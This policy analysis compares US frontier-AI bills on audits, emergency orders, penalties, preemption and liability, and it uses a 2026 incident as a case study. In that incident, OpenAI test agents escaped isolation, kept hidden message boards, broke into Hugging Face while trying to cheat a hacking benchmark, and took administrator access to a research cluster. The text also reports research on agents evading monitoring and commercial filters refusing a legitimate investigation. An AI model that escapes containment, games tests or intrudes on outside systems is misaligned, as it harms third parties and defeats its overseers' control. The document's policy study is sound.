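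The government's recent use of emergency powers over electricity gives critics some support. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run in an emergency. An order that might conflict with environmental rules expires after 90 days, but the department can renew it, much as the Commerce Secretary could renew an order under section 8. The department has used this power to keep open plants that their owners planned to close. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that these orders depart from past practice and rest on "shaky legal ground". Opponents have requested a rehearing of one order, for a Florida plant, in a filing that includes Public Interest Organizations' *Exhibit to Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* (2026).

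Members of both parties are concerned about such powers. In June, a Republican and a Democratic senator proposed barring agencies from halting fully permitted energy projects except in narrowly defined "extreme" circumstances (Siegel, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate duo looks to stop presidential attacks on energy projects*).

Section 8's safeguards would make abuse harder. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, notify Congress within three days and defend the evidence at a hearing. A final order would expire, and officials couldn't get around the process by using another power on the same grounds. But the Secretary is a political appointee and could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would have most of the expertise. If the Under Secretary disagreed, Congress should at least see the objection.

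The delay in court review is more serious. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. A company claiming that the Secretary shut down its model to punish criticism would be challenging a particular order, so the exception might not apply. Anthropic won a similar claim before Judge Lin. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court required clear wording before it would read a law as barring constitutional claims from court, so a judge might hear the case anyway. It would be better to let a company bring a retaliation claim on the first day, with the order staying in force unless the judge suspends it.

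The Secretary could also show favoritism by not acting. Section 8 says the Secretary "may" issue an order, so if an auditor reported that a friendly company's model was about to cause a catastrophe, the Secretary could ignore the warning without giving a reason. Commerce's mandatory twice-yearly reports to Congress would list the orders it issued but wouldn't have to include the warnings it turned down.

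## Checking compliance: agencies, auditors, courts and states

The Commerce Department can act on a warning about a model only if someone who knows the model gives one. Other AI rules also depend on information from inside the developer. An official deciding whether to block a release needs the test results, and one enforcing a training limit needs to know how the chips were used. Investigators tracing a fraud may need the developer's logs. A rule requiring human approval has little effect unless someone can check how long each approval took.

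The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed plan for getting this information. The details here come from the July version, and the revisions Trahan summarized in November may change some of them.

### What developers would publish and report

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the act would require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Each company would set its own danger thresholds, but the Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for every part of the framework, including the thresholds. These minimums matter because breaking a promise in the framework could cost a company up to $1 million a day, which gives companies good reason to promise very little.

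A company could also weaken its framework before explaining why, because it would have 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. If a new model failed a test that the minimum requirements did not include, the developer could drop the test, release the model and justify the change afterward. Congress could prevent this by delaying any change until the company had published its reasons.

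Every frontier developer would also publish a transparency report when it released a new or substantially modified model. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details if it explained the redactions and sent the Under Secretary a complete copy. Knowingly false statements in these reports would violate the act. That ban doesn't cover the regular summaries of internal risk that large developers would send to Commerce, although a general federal law already makes it a crime to lie to the government.

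Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company might decide not to count a model that left its test environment for ten minutes.

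### Two kinds of audit

A large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. A developer with a bad framework would still pass if it had followed it.

Very large developers would need an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private auditor, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The IVO would also review models the company used only internally. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report its findings at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.

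After an IVO recommended a fix, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do in response, and the IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The bill doesn't expressly require the company to make the fix, so the company could apparently reply that it planned to do nothing. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it's unclear whether that phrase applies to developers or only to IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order if the danger was imminent. For less immediate dangers, the main pressure on the company would be embarrassment, since it would have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

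These assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year after the first license to hire an IVO. The first report might come six months after that, about two years after enactment. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, companies would never have to hire one.

### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

An IVO would have to decide whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

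Suppose a hypothetical model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. If another auditor put the chance at 3%, the expected damage would be $300 billion and the model would fail. Nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance of something that has never happened, so the result would depend heavily on which auditor the company hired.

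The test also allows more danger as a model becomes more useful, even if the danger is easy to reduce. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the risk in the first example, preventing $50 billion in expected damage. The company wouldn't have to install it, because the model already passes. Negligence law offers a better test. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Under that approach, the company would have to install the safeguard. An IVO would still need to estimate probabilities, but it could often tell that a cheap filter was worth having without knowing the exact risk.

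### From the draft to the bill

Obernolte and Trahan changed many of these compliance provisions between June and July. The draft's provisions in the table come from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | No funding authorized; fees to cover registration |
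| Outside checks | Licensed IVOs for all large developers | Annual audits for large developers; licensed IVOs as well for very large ones |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, with double back pay | No provision |
| State laws | Displaces those targeting model development, for three years | Displaces those on three subjects, with no expiry |

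Dropping the whistleblower section was probably a mistake, because an employee may know about a problem long before an auditor does. An employee who used the bill's confidential reporting system would get no new protection if a boss guessed who made the report.

A developer would choose and pay its own IVO, as Enron did with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen approved Enron's accounts and collected $52 million from the company in 2000 for auditing and consulting. Enron went bankrupt the next year. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

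The bill would make the IVO immune from lawsuits unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, so victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue it. Without some protection, few firms could get insurance for this work. But immunity this broad would make it less risky for an IVO to write a lenient report to keep its only client. The Under Secretary could remove much of that temptation by assigning IVOs to developers.

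It's also unclear who would apply for a license. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the government should do the first assessments because an independent private market doesn't exist yet, and that approved private firms could gradually take over. Khan, reviewing OpenAI's proposal, similarly suggested that government assessments could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories. The argument for private IVOs is that they are flexible. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praised the bill for licensing organizations to make these judgments instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. However, a government assessor could be just as flexible if Congress let it update its methods.

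### What outsiders have found so far

Two developers have already voluntarily let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reports that the company gave six people from METR access much like an employee's in October 2026. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

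OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outsiders with deep access have found important problems. For example, METR criticized Anthropic's August risk report, which understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that the company wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for models at least as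 capable as GPT-6 Astra.

These results support requiring access, but they come from evaluators that the companies chose to admit. An IVO hired only to satisfy a legal requirement might investigate less thoroughly. Redactions are also a problem, as they were in METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could see an IVO's unredacted report on request, so at least one official could check the material withheld from the public.

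*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent examiners inside developers, modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which already stations staff in its contractors' factories. But examiners also need the power to require changes. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors when it failed in 2023.

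### Choosing an agency

The bills would give enforcement to different departments, each with some relevant experience.

| Enforcer | Bill | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | FRONTIER Act | CAISI already tests frontier models | Small testing office; the department also promotes American business |
| Energy | S. 2938 | National laboratories with nuclear expertise and secure computers | Little experience regulating software companies |
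| Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | CISA responds to cyberattacks | CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 |
| New AI department | S. 5493 | No competing mission | No staff or experience |

None of them would be independent of the White House, because the president can fire the head of any department. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and would not protect the Under Secretary from dismissal. A company with friends in the administration might therefore need to persuade only one person.

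Commerce has the most relevant experience but very little money for this work. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, about what a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every two hours. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, which exists by the department's decision rather than by statute. In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to put the office into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

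Congress could have the Energy Department's laboratories run classified tests and the Commerce Department decide what to do about the results. That would use the strengths of both, but a developer might face two sets of requests for the same information.

### Judges after *Loper Bright*

Judges now have more say over an agency's powers. Under the *Chevron* doctrine (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive. Congress can give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate".

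S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, doesn't define "participate", so if the Energy Department decided that the term meant waiting for the test results, a court could disagree. The FRONTIER Act gives clearer authority in some places, since it directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and criteria for a "substantial modification". It gives no similar instruction for "loss of control" or "imminent".

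A broad power to "make AI safe" would be even riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could make decisions of great economic and political importance. Blocking the release of the country's most valuable software might well be such a decision. If Congress wants an agency to have that power, it should grant it explicitly and specify who defines the technical terms.

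### What $1 million a day means

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, or about 0.7% of revenue. The company would take in enough revenue to cover each day's fine in less than 11 minutes. The table applies the same calculation to the other daily penalties.

| Violation | Daily penalty | Share of $50 billion in revenue over a year |
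|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 | 0.007% |
| S. 5061, failure to give the NSA access | At least $100,000 | At least 0.07% |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and audits | Up to $1 million | 0.7% |
| S. 2938, testing program | At least $1 million | At least 0.7% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, most violations | Up to $2 million | 1.5% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Up to $10 million | 7.3% |
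| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown order | Up to $20 million | 14.6% |

These figures assume a single violation, so a company that ignored several duties at once could owe several times as much. Even so, a fine of 0.7% of revenue is cheap if breaking the rule lets a company release its model months before a competitor. The same fine would be ruinous for a developer that had only just entered the FRONTIER Act's large tier, with $50 million in revenue over three years, because it would be roughly 22 times the company's average annual revenue of about $17 million.

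Fines based on a percentage of revenue would treat the two companies more equally. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the larger company. The law would still need a fixed minimum fine for startups with hardly any revenue, though one much smaller than $365 million. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. Executives who defied the court could be jailed for contempt, which may deter a rich company more than a fine would.

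### Suing after the harm

Congress could instead rely more on lawsuits. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products. People harmed by one could sue its developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue too.

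A lawsuit also lets outsiders see inside a company, because the plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal messages and test results. No agency has to write a standard first. The threat of a suit applies even to small developers and to models below any computing threshold, and it gives companies a reason to keep improving their safeguards beyond the legal minimum.

Product liability works best when the victim is identifiable and the developer can afford to pay. Existing state law already covers some of these cases. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI. A federal law would make the rules more uniform.

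Liability works much worse for catastrophes. A company worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far less reason to prevent one than the damage warrants. Congress could require insurance, but no insurer could cover the whole loss. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, which may be impossible if the attacker used a private copy. Lawyers could investigate the company only after people had died. Liability would therefore be more useful as a supplement to inspections than as a replacement.

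An IVO's report could also affect these cases. A favorable report would help a developer argue that it had been careful, while a recommendation the developer rejected might be the best evidence against it. Developers would therefore have some reason to follow recommendations that the FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly require them to follow.

### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

The dispute over preemption is mainly about the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Congress could set a minimum standard and let states require more, or set a maximum that overrides stricter state rules.

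The Great American AI Act draft would have limited how strict rules on model development could be and left the regulation of use to the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace all three frontier laws. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that its preemption made it "net-negative as written".

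Development and use are also hard to separate. Suppose a state prohibits clinics from using chatbots that recommend drug doses. That looks like a rule on use, but if a clinic can comply only by getting the developer to retrain its model, the developer might argue that the state is regulating development. When the developer sells the chatbot directly to patients, the same company both develops it and offers it for use.

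The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by displacing only state rules related to catastrophic risk that cover transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state could still require developers to test for racial bias, for example. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets. ARI summarizes its view of the act in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

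The clause may not have the effect its sponsors want. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that obligations it enacted in 2025 aren't new. If the clause does displace California's law, it would apparently do so as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers wouldn't need a federal framework until a year later, so neither government could require one in the meantime. Congress could close the gap by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty took effect.

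A second gap would be permanent. The federal duties apply to models above 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. If a developer distilled a dangerous model below the threshold, the federal act wouldn't require a risk report on it, and no state could. A state might still be able to ban its release, because a release ban isn't a rule on transparency, auditing or reporting.

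Supporters of a federal maximum want to avoid what the sponsors' summary, as reported by Ripon Advance, calls a patchwork of state regulations. How hard a patchwork is to comply with depends on the rules. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. Complying would be much harder if two states demanded incompatible safeguards, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state.

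The main argument for a federal minimum is that federal enforcement may be weak. In its September letter, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation told senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Its members ranged from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. States can also try measures that Congress hasn't considered. California's law is only about a year old, and Ziosi (2026) expects in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries it out will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

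The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop, and a lenient federal settlement might end it permanently.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19, the same day as Trahan's summary, would set a federal minimum. Jacobs's office says it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" and leave room for states to set their own safeguards. These duties seem much like the FRONTIER Act's, so if the sponsors try to combine the two, the treatment of state laws may be the hardest difference to settle. They could make federal forms and deadlines uniform nationwide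 while letting states add safeguards, which would spare companies most of the duplicate paperwork.

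## The four instruments applied to the same cases

Congress can set rules that apply before anyone is harmed, or it can make those responsible pay afterward. Release prohibitions, training limits and most oversight mandates work before harm occurs, while usage restrictions, like lawsuits, mostly work afterward. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that help decide between the two approaches.

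The choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the damage, whether anyone would sue it, and what each approach costs to administer. Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

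### The four factors in frontier AI

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument into mathematics. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does damage h. The best level of precaution for society minimizes

x + p(x) × h

A company that worries only about lawsuits minimizes a smaller total:

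x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that somebody sues after an accident, and y is everything the company owns, since it can't lose more than that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would do $1 trillion in damage, and that its probability is 1 divided by the number of millions of dollars the company spends on precautions. Society would want the company to spend $1 billion, which leaves a 0.1% chance of an accident. But if the company has $160 billion in assets and a one-in-four chance of being sued, it would expect an accident to cost it $40 billion. It would then spend $200 million, which leaves a 0.5% chance, five times as high.

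A regulator that requires more spending has to set one standard for everyone, because in Shavell's model it can't tell how dangerous each company is. That standard is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Using both regulation and liability is usually best, because companies that fear lawsuits will do more than the minimum and the regulator can set that minimum lower. This stops working if companies could pay for very little of the damage or would rarely be sued. In the example, a rule requiring $300 million of precautions would raise the company's spending, and liability would add nothing more.

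Developers know far more about their models than the government does, which would normally favor lawsuits. But the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that liability also discourages developers from investigating dangers, because whatever they find may become evidence against them. A regulator may also know things that no single company does. If it received confidential reports from every laboratory, for example, it might notice that several had lost control of models in the same way.

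A developer's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under *strict liability*, which makes a company pay however careful it was, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. *Negligence* makes a company pay only if it was careless, so the safer release at least improves its chances with a jury.

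Insurance doesn't solve this. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, but that expectation doesn't extend to catastrophic risks. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly pay for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could afford. That would give each company a reason to watch the others, but it would also make careful companies pay for a reckless one.

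Lawsuits are cheaper to administer than regulation. Shavell explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a court examines a company's conduct only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check companies that never harm anyone. This is a good reason to rely on lawsuits for the thousands of businesses that use AI, but it matters much less for the about five frontier laboratories.

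Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make liability the main instrument. In an article that LawAI republished, Weil argues that the core problem is that developers don't bear the risks they create, which liability addresses directly. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, as a way to deal with damage too large for a company to pay. This could work only if a near miss leaves a victim who is willing to sue, and the main victim of the best-known near miss so far has not sued.

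### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI never planned to release.

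OpenAI meant the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) to stay offline and apart from each other. They had been getting around both restrictions since May, when the research model was still in training. On May 12 an agent left a note for the others in a shared software service, and on May 26 one reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who later led the security response didn't realize what it meant.

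A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and resumed testing. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

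The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Some agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13 and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The others let the agents run their own code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories, according to Axios.

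Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. Another hesitated because nobody had authorized an attack on a real company, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO". The break-in gained them nothing. Most already had an answer that would have counted, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading would also check how they had found it.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and went public on July 21. OpenAI (2026)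 says it has since deactivated and encrypted the research model.

OpenAI noticed the activity 11 days after the agents got back online and 54 days after one of them first reached the internet. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

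### What the four instruments would have done in July

A release prohibition wouldn't have applied to the research model, because nobody outside OpenAI had access to it. Such a law might even make incidents like this more common, because testing before release means measuring how well a model can hack, often with its safeguards turned down, as OpenAI was doing. A law that requires these tests should also require that they be run in a secure environment.

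The Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493, would have applied much earlier, because its forbidden traits include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the research model was showing signs of that ability by late May. But an enforcer would have had to know what the agents were doing inside a training run, and even the leaders of OpenAI's response didn't know that in early July. The bill's pause on training runs of 10^25 operations or more would have been simpler to enforce, if the model was that large, but it would also have stopped every harmless model of that size.

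After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Congress could require a similar pause after any serious escape. The regulator would only have to show that the escape had happened, which is easier than predicting what a model will be able to do. But such a rule couldn't prevent the first escape, because it would take effect only afterward.

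A usage restriction already existed, because breaking into someone else's computers is illegal. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did this would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the question is harder when an AI agent does it on its own. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that the law professor Ryan Calo doubts a prosecution would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that an appeals court ruled on August 5 that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the same law over Perplexity's shopping agents. Those agents were working for human users, so the ruling doesn't settle cases where nobody asked for the break-in.

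A negligence suit looks more promising. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability doesn't cover a model that escapes during internal use, but negligence does. He would let a jury infer carelessness whenever a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, so victims wouldn't need to find experts willing to testify against the laboratories. Calo also expects later cases to be easier, since developers can no longer say an escape was unforeseeable.

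But Hugging Face has said it won't take legal action for now, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This is an example of Shavell's third factor. A victim may have good reasons not to sue, such as wanting to keep working with the company responsible. State officials may act instead. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' article on the missed warning signs.

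Human oversight failed even though OpenAI staff looked at the June 27 alarm and had the power to stop the test. They chose not to, and a law requiring a shutdown switch wouldn't have changed that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied anyway, because it generally exempts structured testing, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*.

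Reporting deadlines could have helped, depending on when they started. If they had run from the June 27 alarm, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the attack was nearly over. But staff didn't think the alarm justified stopping the test, so they probably wouldn't have thought it worth reporting either. If the deadlines had run from July 19, both reports would have come too late.

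### Subramanyam's containment proposal

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said he wanted the bill to include "explicit containment prescription guidelines," according to Kelley. He said the bill already assumes that companies will contain their models and relies on outside parties to check. He was still seeking advice on how to write the requirement.

A containment rule would regulate testing and internal use, which the release bills mostly leave alone, without banning any model. But it is hard to decide what the rule should require. OpenAI would apparently have met a requirement to test its isolated environment beforehand. The company says it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents broke out through flaws nobody knew about. A detailed technical standard could also go out of date before the agency finished writing it.

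Legislation would probably work better if it assumed that some agents will get out and required developers to notice and respond quickly. OpenAI's own changes offer a model. It now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On June 27 the staff kept the test running without knowing the full story, but under a rule like this their uncertainty would have been a reason to stop.

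An auditor could check whether monitoring covered every test and how quickly staff responded to practice alarms. A false alarm would also do little harm, since stopping a harmless test for a day wastes some computing time. But OpenAI reports that strengthening its security has meant significant costs and delays, and a smaller developer might struggle to keep responders on duty all night.

### A developer that keeps its best model

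Suppose a developer trains a model better at AI research than any model on sale, uses it to design the next model, and sells customers only weaker versions. No model escapes, and nobody outside the company is hurt.

A release prohibition would cover only the weaker versions. It would also give the developer another reason to keep the best one for itself, because selling it would require a government review that internal use would not.

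A limit on training compute would apply to the first large run but might soon become less effective. At the estimated historical pace, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After a year, the developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.5 × 10^25. If its AI doubled the pace of discovery, the halving time would drop to four months and the developer would need only 1.25 × 10^25. The cap would therefore weaken fastest for the company whose AI was speeding up research the most. S. 5493 avoids this problem by naming the ability itself, but someone has to measure it. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only because the company gave it internal data.

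Usage restrictions are of little use here, because writing code and running experiments are legal, and a ban on using AI to design better AI would in effect be a limit on development.

Human oversight might work better when AI helps develop new models than it does for insurance claims or military targets. Nobody can carefully read thousands of small changes a day, but a developer starts only a few very large training runs a year. A law could require named executives to approve each run after an outside evaluator had reported on the model that helped design it. They would have weeks to decide and could be held to a record of their decisions.

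A lawsuit can't help until the model has hurt someone. The developer would also have almost all the information about the risk, so the most useful rules would give the government access to it. Among the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest. It provides for summaries of internal risk every three months, outside reviews of internal models and a power to suspend internal use. Three months may be too long to wait if the model is improving quickly, so a large jump in research speed should trigger a separate report.

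### A criminal with a downloaded model

Suppose instead that a criminal overseas downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to break into an American payroll company. An American release ban couldn't remove the file from the criminal's computer, and a compute cap wouldn't bind the Chinese developer. Chip controls might have delayed the model's development, but they can't affect a model that has already been released. The criminal would also ignore a human-oversight mandate.

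The ban on computer intrusion clearly applies, and here a person did have criminal intent, but investigators don't know who it was. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had more than 17,000 recorded events and outside forensic specialists, and it had reported the attack to the police, but it still didn't know which model the attacker had used. It found out because OpenAI investigated its own systems and came forward, which a criminal won't do.

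The payroll company may be able to sue someone else. Axios notes that an open model makes it harder to decide who should pay, since responsibility might be divided among the model's developer, a cloud provider, the company that customized the model and the user. If the criminal rented computers from an American cloud company that ignored obvious warnings, the payroll company might have a claim. If the criminal used private hardware, there would be nobody the payroll company could easily sue in an American court.

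Rules meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyze the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. It finished in hours what would usually take days. If Congress had made that model unavailable, the investigation would have taken longer. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and OpenAI later accepted the company into a program that gives vetted defenders more access. Approving defenders before an attack would make strict filters less of an obstacle to them.

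For this case, the best approach combines criminal law with better defenses at the companies that criminals target. Restrictions on American models might give those companies time to build defenses, but possibly not much, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its escaped agents soon.

### Combining the instruments

The table compares the usual form of each instrument. Shutdown rules are the main exception in the last column, because they apply to a whole system rather than a single decision.

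| | Release prohibition | Training limit | Usage restriction | Human-oversight mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act regulated | Giving outsiders access to a model | Building a model, or the data center for it | Using any model for a named purpose | Making a decision with AI |
| Trigger | Planned release of a covered model | Computing power or a listed ability | The user's purpose or conduct | A listed kind of decision |
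| Timing | After training, before sale | Before or during training | Usually after the harm | At the moment of decision |
| What the enforcer must know | What the model can do | What the chips are doing, or what the model may become able to do | Who did it, and often what they intended | Whether the person had enough time, information and authority |
| Cost of wrongly forbidding | Customers and defenders wait | Everyone loses the model's benefits | People lose a lawful use | Good decisions take longer |
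| Cost of wrongly allowing | Harm spreads to many users, and published weights can't be recalled | A dangerous model exists and may escape | Victims go unprotected | Mistakes go through with a person's signature |
| Main way around | Keep the model for internal use | Use better methods, distillation or sites abroad | Stay anonymous or operate from abroad | Approve without checking |

A release rule and a containment rule complement each other. The containment rule covers the months before release, including the tests that the release rule requires, and the release rule covers what customers might do with a model that never escaped. A computing threshold and incident reports also complement each other, because the regulator can use the threshold to decide which companies to watch and the reports to decide when to act.

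Liability can support any of these rules by giving developers a reason to do more than the minimum, but only if Congress doesn't make compliance a complete defense. Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that failed to hire independent investigators, which would partly offset the temptation not to look for problems. A developer bankrupted by a catastrophe couldn't pay the full damages, so for those cases the minimum itself has to be strict enough without liability.

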